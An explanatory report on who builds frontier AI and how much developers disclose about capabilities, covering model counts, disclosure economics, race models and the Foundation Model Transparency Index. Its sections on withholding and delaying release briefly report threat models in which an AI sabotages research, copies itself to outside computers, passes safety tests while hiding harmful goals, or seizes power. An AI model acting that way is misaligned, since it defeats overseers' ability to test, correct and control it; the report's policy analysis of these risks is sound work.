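# Who builds frontier AI systems and whether developers disclose their capabilities

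## Who builds frontier AI and what disclosure means

A frontier AI system is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability yet reached. "General-purpose" means that one model can draft a contract, repair software and work through a physics problem, whereas a narrow system does a single job such as playing chess. Developers train these models with a program that adjusts a huge set of internal numbers, called parameters, to improve the model's outputs, which takes enormous computing power. Companies build nearly all publicly known frontier systems. Governments mostly buy the systems, test them, or classify how they use them.

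Most of what the public knows about a leading model's abilities comes from the firm that trained it or from tests that the firm made possible. A state laboratory or a university might disclose more or less than a firm does. If a sponsor hid a project completely, the public record would contain no sign of it.

### Capability, compute and internal deployment

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, defines capabilities as the tasks a system can perform and how competently it performs them, in specific conditions. The same model can fail a problem when it has to answer at once but solve it when it has more computing time to work through the steps. A score therefore depends partly on the choices of the tester, who is often the developer.

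"Frontier" is harder to define. Bengio and colleagues describe frontier AI as "particularly capable general-purpose AI" without setting a threshold. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a database of AI models, counts a model as frontier if it ranked in the top ten by training compute when it was released. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). The top-ten threshold rises as developers train larger models. Epoch AI also uses a fixed threshold of 10^23 FLOP for what it calls large-scale models.

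As a yardstick, compute has a big advantage over capability because outsiders can estimate it, though only roughly. When a developer publishes no figure, Epoch AI estimates one from the chips and the training time, or from the model's design and the amount of training data, and grades its confidence in the estimate. A "confident" estimate should be right within a factor of 3 in either direction, a "likely" one within 10 and a "speculative" one within 30. A speculative estimate of 10^26 FLOP could thus mean anything from about 3 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^27, a range wide enough to move a model into or out of the top ten.

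Apollo Research, a group that tests models for dangerous behaviour, defines internal deployment in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) as the use of a model only inside the organisation that built it. It expects the most advanced systems to exist first, and perhaps only, inside the companies, because a company can use them to automate its own research out of its competitors' sight. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) also includes models that a developer sells but uses internally as well, for example to generate training data or maintain its core infrastructure. This wider definition makes sense for assessing the risk of an accident inside a company, but Apollo Research's is better for studying what outsiders cannot know, since paying customers can at least test a model that is on sale.

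Internal use of AI systems affects more than the company. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes it as "upstream" of public release, because a company that uses its best system to speed up research is deciding, out of public view, which products will exist later and when.

A withheld model is one that outsiders know exists but that is not generally available. Anthropic's Mythos was withheld for a time, and Charnock and colleagues note that the company published detailed test results for it before release. A covert project is one whose sponsor conceals its existence.

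### The types of builder

Some commercial companies, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, are closed developers. They keep the trained parameters on servers they control, and customers use the model through an app or a programming interface (API). Others are open-weight developers, which let anyone download the parameters. Anyone with the hardware can then test the model without asking permission, whatever its developer chose to disclose. The parameters reveal much less about how the developer made the model.

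Universities and non-profits also train models, usually much smaller ones. According to Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026*, Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, has nearly 90 times as many parameters as OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. OLMo comes close to Grok 4 on several benchmarks, but it is a much smaller project.

Government bodies could in principle build frontier systems themselves, but the most prominent open American effort relies on private companies. This effort, the Genesis Mission, is led by the US Department of Energy and set out to speed up AI development and scientific discovery, with goals that drew comparison to the Manhattan Project. Wilkinson (2026) reported in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* that Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were among the firms behind a $2.4 billion commitment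 of AI tools and computing credits. The mission's director, Darío Gil, said in FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* that "We are limited by funding". The mission is evidence of what one government does openly, but we can infer very little from it about what any government does in secret.

Projects of any of these types could be covert, whether run by a company, an army, or a company working under contract to an army.

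Some real cases don't fit the types neatly. In June 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov, versions of its Claude models for US national security agencies. Only people who work in classified environments can use them, and a person familiar with the product told reporters that those environments include top-secret ones, according to Washington Technology's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (2025). The builder is commercial, but much of the secrecy comes from the customer, so sorting models only by type of builder would put Claude Gov in the same category as an ordinary chatbot.

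### What the counts show

The best-known figures on who builds AI come from Stanford HAI, which draws on Epoch AI's database. It counts 95 "notable" models for 2025, of which 87 (91.6%) came from industry, one from academia, five from collaborations between industry and academia, and two from other sources. The count has no separate category for governments, so any government model would presumably be one of the last two.

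Four companies released about half of the 95 notable models, with 19 from OpenAI, 12 from Google, 11 from Alibaba and 7 from Anthropic. Developers offered 45 of the 95 through an API, the most common form of access. They kept the training code private for 80 models and made it open source for only 4.

The "industry" category is slightly too broad. Our World in Data's *Affiliation of research teams building notable AI systems, by year of publication* counts a model as a collaboration only when at least 30% of its authors come from each side, so a company paper with a fifth of its authors at universities would apparently count as industry. "Notable" is also a much looser standard than "frontier", and development of the most powerful systems is probably even more concentrated. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* credits those systems to "a handful of companies and research labs".

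Stanford HAI published two versions of the counts by country. The report chapter gives the United States 50 notable models in 2025 and China 30. The chapter's web page, Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), gives 59 and 35. The chapter's figures are consistent with its total of 95 models. Together with 5 for South Korea and one each for Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom, they add up to 89. The web page's two figures alone add up to 94, which leaves almost none for other countries unless many models count for both the United States and China. Some models do count for more than one country, since one author at an institution in a country is enough to credit that country. The most likely explanation for the discrepancy is that the two versions use different snapshots of a database that Epoch AI keeps adding to. The chapter dates its snapshot to February 12, 2026, and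 its charts match its text, so 50 and 30 are the safer figures. The United States leads China by about five to three in both versions.

Private companies also hold most of the computing power needed to build AI systems. Epoch AI estimates that the private sector's share of the world's AI computing capacity rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. Public clusters grew by a factor of 1.8 a year, while private ones grew by a factor of 2.7. By the end of 2025, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the total that Epoch AI tracks. Stanford HAI puts the world total at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, a unit equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 AI chip. The estimates for China leave out smuggled chips, and Epoch AI warns that a chip in its Chinese category does not necessarily belong to the Chinese government.

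None of this can rule out covert frontier models. Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, which sets out the database's entry rules, requires "reliable documentation" that a model exists. Staff find candidates by watching the news, benchmarks and releases from the main laboratories. The notability criteria also favor publicly known models, since heavy citation requires a paper, a million monthly users require a product, and a claim to be the best in the world usually requires a score on a public benchmark. A secret model could meet the training cost criterion, which starts at $1 million, but it would still be excluded for lack of documentation. Stanford HAI cautions that the dataset is not a census of all AI models. The 91.6% is a share of known models, so it would be the same however many were hidden.

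### What a developer can disclose, and to whom

Disclosure can cover a model's existence, how the developer made it, what it can do, and how people use it. A developer may be open about some of these and secretive about others. Capability disclosure means telling people outside the organisation what the model can do. A developer can tell the public, typically in a system card, which reports a model's test results, risks and safeguards. It can tell chosen partners, such as customers or outside testers who have signed a confidentiality agreement, or tell a regulator in confidence. It can also keep the information to itself.

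Others have drawn up similar grids. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, proposed that details of how developers build and deploy their systems should go only to governments, while findings about risks and safeguards should also go to other developers and independent experts. Charnock and colleagues apply a similar idea to internal models, proposing a summary for the public and sensitive details for trusted third parties and regulators. Both schemes set out what a cooperative developer should report, so neither deals much with the two possibilities that matter most for secrecy, which are a model that nobody outside the developer has heard of and a fact that the developer shares with no one.

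Disclosure can be uneven even for a single product, such as Claude Gov. The table draws on Anthropic's 2025 announcement, *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers*.

| | Told to the public | Open to chosen partners (the agencies) | Left out of the announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| That it exists | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| How Anthropic made it | Custom models, built on customers' feedback | Unknown | Training data, methods and compute |
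| What it can do | Four improvements in words, among them fewer refusals over classified material | Agencies can try it on their own work | Test scores |
| How people use it | Possible uses, such as intelligence analysis; agencies already have it | Each agency knows its own use | Which agencies, and for which tasks |

The last column covers two audiences together because a reader of the announcement cannot tell whether Anthropic gave the missing test scores to a government body in confidence or to nobody. The difference matters a lot for oversight.

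The rows also overlap. Analysts who lack a compute figure sometimes infer one from benchmark scores, as Stanford HAI notes, so a developer that publishes what a model can do also reveals something about how it made the model. Kolt and colleagues found the same overlap with alignment techniques, the methods that make a model behave as its developer intends, which count as both a capability and a safeguard.

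The information in a filled cell may also be wrong. Charnock and colleagues concede that outsiders without access to an internal model can hardly check a report about it, and that a developer could understate the risks. They think the incentives to mislead are weak because a written record could later embarrass the company. That argument works best when someone is likely to discover the deception later, which is a fair assumption only if the model will eventually go on sale.

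### Why comparisons between builders are hard

Every comparison between types of AI developer is observational, because nobody has assigned secrecy to developers at random. Developers that publish a lot also differ in other ways from those that publish little, and any of those differences could explain the result. For example, open-weight developers let outsiders examine their models freely, but on Epoch AI's measure of cyber capabilities, the best open-weight model matches closed models from six to seven months earlier. If closed developers say less about dangerous abilities, that may be because they are closed, or because their models have more of those abilities to report. This problem is greater in comparisons with non-profits, because they build much smaller models.

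Small samples also make it hard to compare types of developer. In 2025, companies produced 87 notable models and universities produced one, while no models from covert projects are available to compare. Comparing disclosures from the same developer, such as what Anthropic published about Claude Gov and about its commercial models, removes some of the differences. However, the customer and purpose still vary along with the level of secrecy.

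## Theory: why developers reveal or hide what their models can do

Developers know more about their models than outsiders do. Economists have long studied the same situation in other markets, where a seller knows the quality of a product and the buyer does not. Their theories predict which sellers will reveal what they know. The predictions depend on a few conditions, such as whether outsiders can check a claim. A company and a secret state project meet those conditions to very different degrees.

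### Why silence can look like weakness

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a monopolist who sells apples in boxes that hold up to 100. The seller knows how many apples are in each box. He can say nothing or be vague, but he can't lie, because anyone can count the apples after the sale. If he promises at least six apples, customers should conclude that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have promised seven. If he promises nothing, they should assume the box is empty. His best policy is therefore to state the exact number.

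Economists call this result unravelling. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose that each AI developer has a model whose quality is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100. A developer's payoff is the quality that outsiders infer, less any cost of disclosing. If every developer stayed silent, outsiders would assume that each model had the average quality, 50. Any developer above 50 would then gain by publishing. The remaining silent developers would average 25, so those between 25 and 50 would publish too. That would lower the silent average to 12.5, and the process would continue until only a developer at 0 had no reason to publish.

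Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result with a salesman who can withhold facts but not misstate them. The buyer responds with "extreme skepticism" and assumes that anything missing is bad. The result holds only if the buyer can tell that something is missing. Milgrom acknowledges that this is a strong assumption, because the buyer must be able to verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know." People outside an AI company can rarely verify such a statement, since they don't know which tests the company ran.

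Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only some of the salesman's facts. The salesman then reports as many as the buyer can absorb, choosing the most favorable. A developer with forty test results and room for ten in an announcement would choose its best ten. This is selective reporting, which means publishing only some results in a way that changes the impression given. Milgrom's buyer knows how many facts there are and assumes the missing ones are less favorable, so he isn't fooled. A reader who doesn't know how many tests the developer ran can't make that correction.

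### When disclosure has a cost

In 1983 the accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia added a fixed cost of disclosure, such as the expense of preparing a report or having it audited. Suppose the cost is 20. Developers above some threshold T will publish, and those below it will stay silent. Quality is evenly spread, so the silent developers average T/2. A developer at the threshold does equally well by publishing, which gives it T − 20, or staying silent, which gives it T/2, so T = 40.

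Developers above 40 therefore disclose, and outsiders estimate the silent ones at 20. A developer at 39 would get 19 by publishing and 20 by staying silent, so it stays silent. In this example the threshold is twice the cost, so nobody discloses if the cost is 50 or more.

Disclosure lowers developers' average payoff from 50 to 38. It changes which developers get credit but leaves the average credit at 50, and the 60% who disclose pay 20 each. In *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a set of Stanford teaching notes, Smith points out that a firm would prefer to commit in advance never to disclose. But once a developer knows it has a strong model, it has a reason to break that commitment.

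The harm AI developers fear most depends on what they disclose, so a fixed cost describes it poorly. A mediocre score is of little use to a rival, but evidence of a breakthrough could prompt rivals to copy it, thieves to steal it or a government to restrict it. Alfred Wagenhofer modeled this kind of danger in 1990. In his model, as described by Suijs (1999) in *Costly Disclosures in a Voluntary Disclosure Model with an Opponent*, an opponent such as a competitor takes harmful action only if it believes that the firm's value is above a certain level.

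Suppose, then, that disclosure is free up to a quality of 80 and costs 60 above it. Now both the weakest and the strongest developers may stay silent. Call the upper limit of the weak group d. Publishing is free for a developer at d, so it is indifferent only if d equals the average quality of everyone who is silent. The weak group covers a range of d points and averages d/2. The strong group covers 20 points and averages 90. This gives:

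d = (d × d/2 + 20 × 90) / (d + 20)

which rearranges to d² + 40d − 3,600 = 0, so d is about 43.2. Developers below about 43 and above 80 stay silent, and outsiders put the average silent developer at about 43. Even a developer with a perfect 100 prefers silence, because publishing would give it only 40. Nearly a third of the silent developers have models above 80, so the outsiders' estimate is right on average but badly wrong about the developers that matter most.

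Other outcomes are also possible. If outsiders assumed that every silent developer had a quality of 0, then even a developer at 81 would rather publish and get 21, and everyone would disclose. There is also an intermediate equilibrium, in which developers below about 26 and between 80 and about 86 stay silent. The outcome therefore depends heavily on what outsiders expect, and more developers could disclose if outsiders routinely assumed the worst about silent ones. Some would still stay silent if disclosure also had a fixed cost, because Suijs proves that any such cost, however small, rules out full disclosure.

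Smith's notes distinguish good news that leads competitors to produce less, such as evidence of a big technical lead, from good news that leads them to produce more, such as evidence of high demand. Firms have good reason to publish the first kind. The notes also describe a 1990 model by Masako Darrough and Neal Stoughton in which an established firm faces one possible new competitor. If the competitor will probably enter anyway, the firm gains little by hiding good news, and unravelling returns. The leading AI companies already have rich and determined rivals, which suggests that publishing a high score does them little harm. Publishing the method behind it could do them a lot of harm, which may be why so few developers release their training code.

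### When there may be nothing to disclose

Silence is also hard to interpret when outsiders don't know whether a developer has any results. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why managers withhold information that would be harmless to release, such as earnings forecasts. One of his answers, worked through in Smith's notes, is that investors can't tell a manager with bad news from one with no news.

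The free-disclosure example changes if a quarter of developers have never run the relevant test and can't prove that they haven't. Their quality averages 50. The other developers publish their results only if their quality is at least 33⅓. A third of them fall below that threshold and stay silent. This group is also a quarter of all developers, and its quality averages 16⅔. Because the two silent groups are the same size, their combined average is 33⅓, exactly what a developer at the threshold would get by publishing.

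If only 1% of developers had no results, developers scoring below about 9 could still hide among them. As the share without results grows, the threshold rises toward the average score of 50 but never passes it, so in this model a developer with an above-average score always discloses it. Outsiders' doubt about whether results exist can therefore explain why developers hide poor scores, but a developer that hides an excellent one must have some other motive.

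Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, consider managers who stay silent until investors learn bad news on their own, then release figures showing that things are not as bad as investors feared. Investors can then tell that the managers had been withholding the figures. An AI developer would reveal its own withholding in the same way if it answered a damaging outside test with better internal results that it had never mentioned.

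Developers may also be unsure how an audience will react. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) gives uncertainty about the audience's preferences as another reason unravelling fails. For example, a high score for finding security flaws could win over a corporate customer but alarm a regulator.

### Claims that nobody can check

All these models assume that whatever a developer discloses is true. Grossman uses the example of a doctor to explain why this matters. A patient can check which medical school the doctor attended, but not the claim "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world," partly because nobody has defined "best". Any doctor can make the same claim without penalty.

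An AI developer might tell investors that an unreleased model does the work of a good researcher. If nobody outside the company can test the model, a developer with a much weaker one can make the same claim, and has a motive to do so if investors believe even part of it. Sensible investors will discount all such claims, which hurts the developer that was telling the truth. Developers have the opposite motive with a regulator who might restrict a dangerous model, because they benefit if it seems less capable. When outsiders can't check, a developer could therefore overstate a model's abilities in a fundraising pitch and understate them in a safety report.

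Grossman's remedy for quality that buyers can't check is a warranty. A buyer who can't judge how well a car is built can still tell when it breaks down, and a seller of bad cars can't afford to guarantee them against breakdowns. A developer could offer customers a similar guarantee on a product it sells, but a model used only internally has no customers to compensate.

Even when checking is possible, companies may find it easier to seem trustworthy than to help people check. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) applies the Grossman and Milgrom models to AI output and concludes that, as more people use AI, companies have an incentive to give users cues of trustworthiness instead of material that makes answers easy to verify. The paper discusses chatbot answers, but the incentive seems much the same for developers' announcements, which most readers will never check.

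### Companies, agencies and covert projects

These theoretical models fit commercial developers best. A company gains from looking capable, because customers and investors reward it, and it loses if rivals learn too much. It should therefore publish checkable scores that help sell a product, keep quiet about its methods, and say least about any internal system that gives it an unusual lead.

A developer can also announce an ability without releasing the model. In *The Hidden AI Frontier*, written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Acharya and Delaney describe an OpenAI model that reached gold-medal level on the world's most prestigious mathematics competition months before the company planned to release it. Such a result suits a company that wants to keep its methods secret, because outsiders can check the answers if the company publishes them, and the answers reveal little about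 how the model works.

Smith's notes cite a statistical study of company forecasts, which found that voluntary disclosure models can't account for how often managers publish bad news. Managers may publish it because they want a reputation for candor or fear lawsuits if they stay silent. AI companies could have the same motives when they describe failures and risks in their system cards, so an unflattering system card doesn't prove that the company has disclosed everything.

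A government agency has no shares to sell and few customers to attract. It mainly needs to impress the officials who set its budget, and it can brief them in secret. If an agency valued the public's opinion of its model a tenth as much as a company does, a cost of 5 in the fixed-cost example would be enough to stop every agency from disclosing, compared with 50 for every company. Agencies sometimes want to be seen as strong, for example to deter an adversary or recruit scientists, but an agency's silence is still much weaker evidence of a poor model than a company's silence.

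These disclosure models hardly apply to a covert project. Unravelling requires outsiders to notice a developer's silence, and they can't notice the silence of a project they don't know exists. The project's sponsor may also want outsiders to infer a quality of zero, which is the reverse of what a company wants. A government with no covert project can't distinguish itself from one that has a project, because it can't prove that it has no secret laboratory. Theory therefore predicts a complete lack of announcements whether there are several covert projects or none.

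### Openness and the race between developers

Whether developers should be open is a separate dispute. Bostrom (2017), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, distinguishes several kinds of openness, including openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals. He expects the short-term effects of more openness to be mostly good. In the long run, he thinks openness about safety measures and goals is plausibly beneficial, but he is less sure about source code, science and possibly capabilities. His main concern is that openness could intensify a race in which competitors accept a higher risk of catastrophe to finish first.

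Future of Life Institute's *Should AI Be Open* illustrates the worry about openness with a cautious Dr. Good, who works out how to build a superintelligence but holds off until she can test it. If she has put her work online, a Dr. Amoral can download the plans and switch the machine on, so the most careless person in the world decides when that happens. The usual reply is that secrecy could concentrate power. In *Clopen AI* (2016), a discussion of which parts of AI research should be open, Krakovna notes that many people fear leaving a few developers to create such a system and choose its values. Both arguments are mainly about sharing the means to build an AI. Publishing a test score shares much less, although it does show rivals what is possible.

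Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, used a mathematical model of the AI race to show that more information about capabilities can make disaster more likely. Each team has a level of capability and chooses how much effort to put into safety, which slows it down. The fastest team wins, and the winner's safety level determines the chance of avoiding disaster. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) explains, the model compares teams that know nobody's capability, teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's.

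A simple version with two teams shows how this works. Each team's capability is a random number from 0 to 100, and each chooses a safety level from 0 to 100, which is also the percentage chance of avoiding disaster if that team wins. The team with the higher value of capability minus safety wins. Each team considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. (These numbers are illustrative too.)

- If neither team knows any capability, both choose a safety level of 50. Near that level, a little more safety costs a team as much in lost chances of winning as it gains in a safer victory. The risk of disaster is 50%.
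- If both capabilities are public, the leader can afford only as much safety as its lead. If it chose any more, the other team could win by cutting its own safety to almost nothing. The average gap between two random numbers from 0 to 100 is about 33, so the average risk is 67%.

A close race is the most dangerous, because a leader that knows its lead is tiny has almost nothing to spend on safety.

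Real developers, however, know something about their own models, and secrecy can only stop them from learning about each other's. In the same example, a team that knows only its own capability sets its safety at half that number. The winner's capability averages about 67, so its safety averages 33 and the risk is again 67%, which means secrecy between rivals doesn't reduce the risk here. It does help under other assumptions. If capabilities range from 0 to 200 while safety still stops at 100, the risk is about 33% when the teams keep their capabilities secret and 42% when they reveal them. The model therefore gives some support to secrecy between rivals, but much less than the comparison with total ignorance suggests.

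Uncertainty about who is ahead might also make it easier for countries to stop racing. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models two countries deciding whether to build superintelligence, notes that a moratorium is stable in more cases when this uncertainty is greater. Its model covers a single round and doesn't yet include that uncertainty. A real moratorium would also need each side to believe that the other had stopped, which is hard if both are good at hiding their work.

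Secrecy may also keep information from the public but not from rivals. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) describes games in which players acted out an AI race. Theft of model parameters or algorithmic secrets was one of the most common events, and the victims often found out only late in the game. If that happens in reality, rivals will have the information that makes the race dangerous in the race model, and the public will have none. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that racing tends to promote secrecy, which makes proper public debate about the risks harder.

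### Withholding dangerous capabilities

The case for withholding is clearest when a model could help someone cause mass harm. Acharya and Delaney argue that internal models are the first to develop abilities in areas such as cyberattacks and bioweapon design, which makes them prime targets for theft. Announcing that such a model exists shows thieves where to look. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, argues for more transparency in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), but concedes that hiding a model's existence or abilities provides some security.

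Whether disclosure helps or harms security depends on who would use the information. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) cites work by Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, who argued in 2020 that the balance between helping attackers and helping defenders varies by field. They warned AI researchers against simply adopting the customs of software security, where people who find a flaw commonly report it so it can be fixed. A software company can often issue a fix within days, but no one can protect people against a new virus that quickly.

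In cybersecurity, the case for silence may be getting weaker. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), a game-theoretic study of how to release AI models that are useful for both attack and defense, argues that as AI makes it almost free to search for security flaws, attackers will find them whether or not anyone discloses them, so silence mainly keeps defenders from learning about them. This argument assumes that attackers have capable models of their own, so it is weaker in the months when only one developer has the ability.

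METR's main objection is that a model can be dangerous before it is released. Thieves could steal it, employees could misuse it, and it could pursue goals its developers never intended, perhaps by sabotaging research or copying itself to outside computers. Testing a model just before release doesn't address these risks. If the developer has also kept the model secret, the public bears the risk without knowing about it. METR also thinks people need to know about some abilities so they can protect themselves. For example, someone who knows that AI can produce a photorealistic image of any scene will be more suspicious of a shocking photograph.

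METR doesn't ask developers to publish everything, and compares a dangerous ability to a previously unknown software flaw, which a responsible finder reports without immediately making it public. A developer could withhold a model and the details of its most dangerous abilities but still disclose that the model exists, what general kinds of risk it poses and how the company is guarding it. This seems the strongest position for most dangerous capabilities, since the general facts help the public far more than they help a bioweapon designer. But once a developer discloses that a model exists, it loses the protection of thieves not knowing there is anything to steal.

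### Delaying public release

AI Futures, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, questions whether delaying a release makes people safer. Its *Beware delaying public deployment* (2026), published while Anthropic was withholding Mythos, is mainly about the danger that an AI, or a few people who control one, could seize power.

One argument against delaying release is that it does little about the main danger, which arises while companies are building new models. A company uses its best AI internally to help create the next one. If the internal AI has harmful goals and does most of the research, it can pass those goals on to its successor. Testing the successor before release comes too late to prevent this, and an AI capable of taking over may also be able to pass the tests. Delay also widens the internal-public gap, the difference in time or capability between a developer's best internal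 model and its best released one. A wide gap leaves the public and most officials with an outdated idea of what AI can do, and it concentrates control of the most powerful tools among a few people.

The essay recommends against delaying release unless the developer also slows down development and internal use. For models that can nearly automate AI research, it suggests releasing them to the public before using them for that research. It argues that giving access to a small group of outside partners is a poor substitute for public release because it misses most of the benefits.

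The obvious objection is that delay reduces misuse. The essay accepts that it probably does in the short term, but considers the effect unclear over the next few years and probably harmful in the long run, because society would have less practice dealing with powerful AI. It also suggests that developers could always keep public models well behind the frontier while giving defenders the stronger ones, which could work better than either immediate release or occasional delay. This would be expensive and take a lot of discipline, and a sudden jump in what the public could use might then catch everyone unprepared.

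According to the essay, another problem is plausibly the biggest downside of release: it speeds up AI research everywhere. Rivals can use a released model to automate their own work or train new models on its answers. Both uses leave less time to prepare and shrink the leader's lead, and in the race model a smaller lead means less safety. Developers can try to block such uses, but a rival doesn't have to reveal why it is asking a question.

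Disclosure alone could provide some of the benefits of release. A developer that withholds a model can still publish detailed test results, as Anthropic did for Mythos, and officials could use them to prepare. But readers have to trust those results. Once a model is on sale, thousands of people with no ties to the developer can test the developer's claims, just as Grossman's apple buyers could check the seller's. Outsiders cannot do this with a model that is only used internally. This is a strong reason to prefer short delays before release for most models. It is a weaker reason for a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon, because a single successful misuse could do more harm than years of better public information could make up for.

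## Comparing what developers publish

If the theory is right, AI companies should publish test scores that help sell a product and keep quiet about how they made it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) provides the most detailed evidence on whether they do. It scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what each one tells the public about its flagship model. The average was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generator company Midjourney each scored 14.

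### How the Transparency Index works

The researchers call their questions indicators, and each is worth one point. Thirty-four cover what went into the model, such as training data, human labor and computing power. Thirty cover the model itself, including its abilities, its risks and how the company released it. The other 36 cover what happens after release, such as who uses the model and how the company enforces its rules.

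Two researchers independently scored every answer, agreed 89% of the time, and settled the rest by discussion. They then sent each company its draft score and let it correct mistakes or disclose more, which raised the average score by almost 10 points. A company's result therefore depends partly on how much effort it puts into the exercise. The scorers judged whether an answer was specific enough, not whether it was true. A company could sometimes earn a point by admitting it lacked the information and naming the supplier that had it.

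Writer, which sells AI to businesses, came second to IBM with 72, and the Israeli company AI21 Labs came third with 66. Anthropic was far behind them with 46, followed by Google with 41, Amazon 39, OpenAI 35, DeepSeek 32, Meta 31, Alibaba 26 and Mistral 18. (The paper also gives Anthropic 43 and Meta 28 in places, but only the higher figures produce its published average of 40.69.) Wan and colleagues suggest that the big American companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but gain little from a high one, which would explain why so many of them scored in the middle.

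### Scores published, methods hidden

All of the 13 companies except Midjourney published the results of capability tests. Only AI21 Labs and IBM also published the code and prompts outsiders would need to rerun them. No company adequately disclosed how much of the test material was also in its training data. This overlap matters because a model trained on the test questions can score well by reproducing memorized answers.

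Companies said much less about what went into their models. On average they earned 15% of the points for training data, such as its size and languages, and 26% for compute. Anthropic and OpenAI earned none of the nine compute points, and Google earned one. Only IBM and Writer disclosed how much compute they used for the final training run. Epoch AI's estimates suggest that the models that used the most compute came from the companies that disclosed the least about it.

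The companies' own explanations fit the models in which disclosure helps competitors. Google told the researchers that compute figures, combined with other details, could give rivals an idea of its approach. Anthropic gave the same answer, that the information was proprietary, for 27 of the 100 indicators. The risk of lawsuits also deters disclosure, because a company that describes its training data may help copyright owners sue it. Anthropic settled one copyright lawsuit for $1.5 billion. Legal risk may also explain why only four companies published the results of pre-release risk tests when they released their models, since a person harmed by a model could use an admitted risk in court.

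The total score is a poor guide to capability disclosure because only four of the indicators concern capabilities and five concern risks. These nine matter most for knowing what a model can do. IBM earned eight of the nine points, Anthropic and OpenAI four each, DeepSeek and Meta three each, Google two and xAI one. Anthropic scored 11 points higher than OpenAI overall, despite their tie on these indicators.

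Across a much larger set of models, developers also disclose less about their methods than they used to. Stanford HAI found that in 2020 notable models were about as likely to come with open-source training code as with no code, but by 2025 open-source code had become rare. Missing figures can also mislead people who study the field. Stanford HAI thinks models have probably kept growing, although the largest reported parameter counts have stayed near 1 trillion for three years, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer report the sizes of several of their largest models and estimates of training compute have kept rising.

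### Which companies disclose more

The table gives the average Transparency Index score for different groups of companies, with and without IBM, because IBM's score is high enough to considerably raise a group's average.

| Group | Companies | Average score | Average without IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sells mainly to businesses | 4 | 68.0 | 59.0 |
| Sells to businesses and consumers | 7 | 30.3 | 30.3 |
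| Sells mainly to consumers | 2 | 22.5 | 22.5 |
| Open-weight flagship model | 5 | 50.0 | 38.8 |
| Closed flagship model | 8 | 34.9 | 34.9 |
| Based in the United States | 9 | 43.0 | 36.5 |
| Based elsewhere | 4 | 35.5 | 35.5 |

Without IBM, the regional gap almost disappears and the gap between open and closed developers shrinks from 15 points to 4. Only the gap between business models remains large. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers take on some of a model's risks, so they want to know about its training data and safety tests, while most consumers have little use for such details. But one company declined to take part because it thought this type of transparency was inappropriate for firms that sell to businesses.

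Self-reporting doesn't explain the gap. Writing its own report for the Index tends to raise a company's score, and all four companies that sell mainly to businesses did so, but the other three that did (Google, Meta and OpenAI) averaged only 36.

Open-weight developers' scores fall into two groups. IBM and AI21 Labs averaged about 80, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose models are far more influential, averaged about 30. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), by members of the same research team, warns against assuming that a company that releases its weights will be open about anything else. But the Index gives only one point for open weights, which probably undervalues them, since they let outsiders test a model's capabilities.

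### How much of the fall is real

The average fell by 17 points between 2024 and 2025, but the researchers scored different companies in the two years. Nine companies appear in both editions. Their scores allow a rough breakdown of the fall:

- About 3 points came from the departure of five developers that had scored above average in 2024.
- About 8.5 points came from the arrival of Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, which averaged 21.5.
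- The other 5 or 6 points came from lower scores at the nine companies in both editions.

About two-thirds of the fall therefore comes from the change in companies. The rest is also hard to interpret, because the indicators changed. Only nine of the 100 stayed the same, while 55 were new and the researchers rewrote, split or merged the others. Some indicators became stricter. For example, a company could previously earn a point for a vague description of what its model could do, but now it has to list the abilities it specifically trained the model to have.

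Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) also found that only 30% of the companies the researchers contacted in 2025 agreed to submit a report, down from 74% in 2024. When a company refused, the researchers sometimes wrote the report themselves from its public documents. These reports averaged 25 points, compared with 54 for those the companies wrote.

Part of that difference exists because a company can use its report to publish facts that nobody else could have found. In 2024 companies did this for almost 17 indicators on average. But the less cooperative companies also seem more secretive in general. On six indicators that depend on something already public, such as open weights or terms of use, they averaged 3.5 points, while the companies that wrote their own reports averaged 4.6.

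Only two of the nine returning companies, Anthropic and Mistral, stopped writing their own reports. Together they lost 42 points, most of the net loss across all nine. The other seven fell by only one or two points on average. But part of Mistral's drop reflected a real decrease in openness, because the researchers scored an open-weight model in 2024 and a closed one in 2025.

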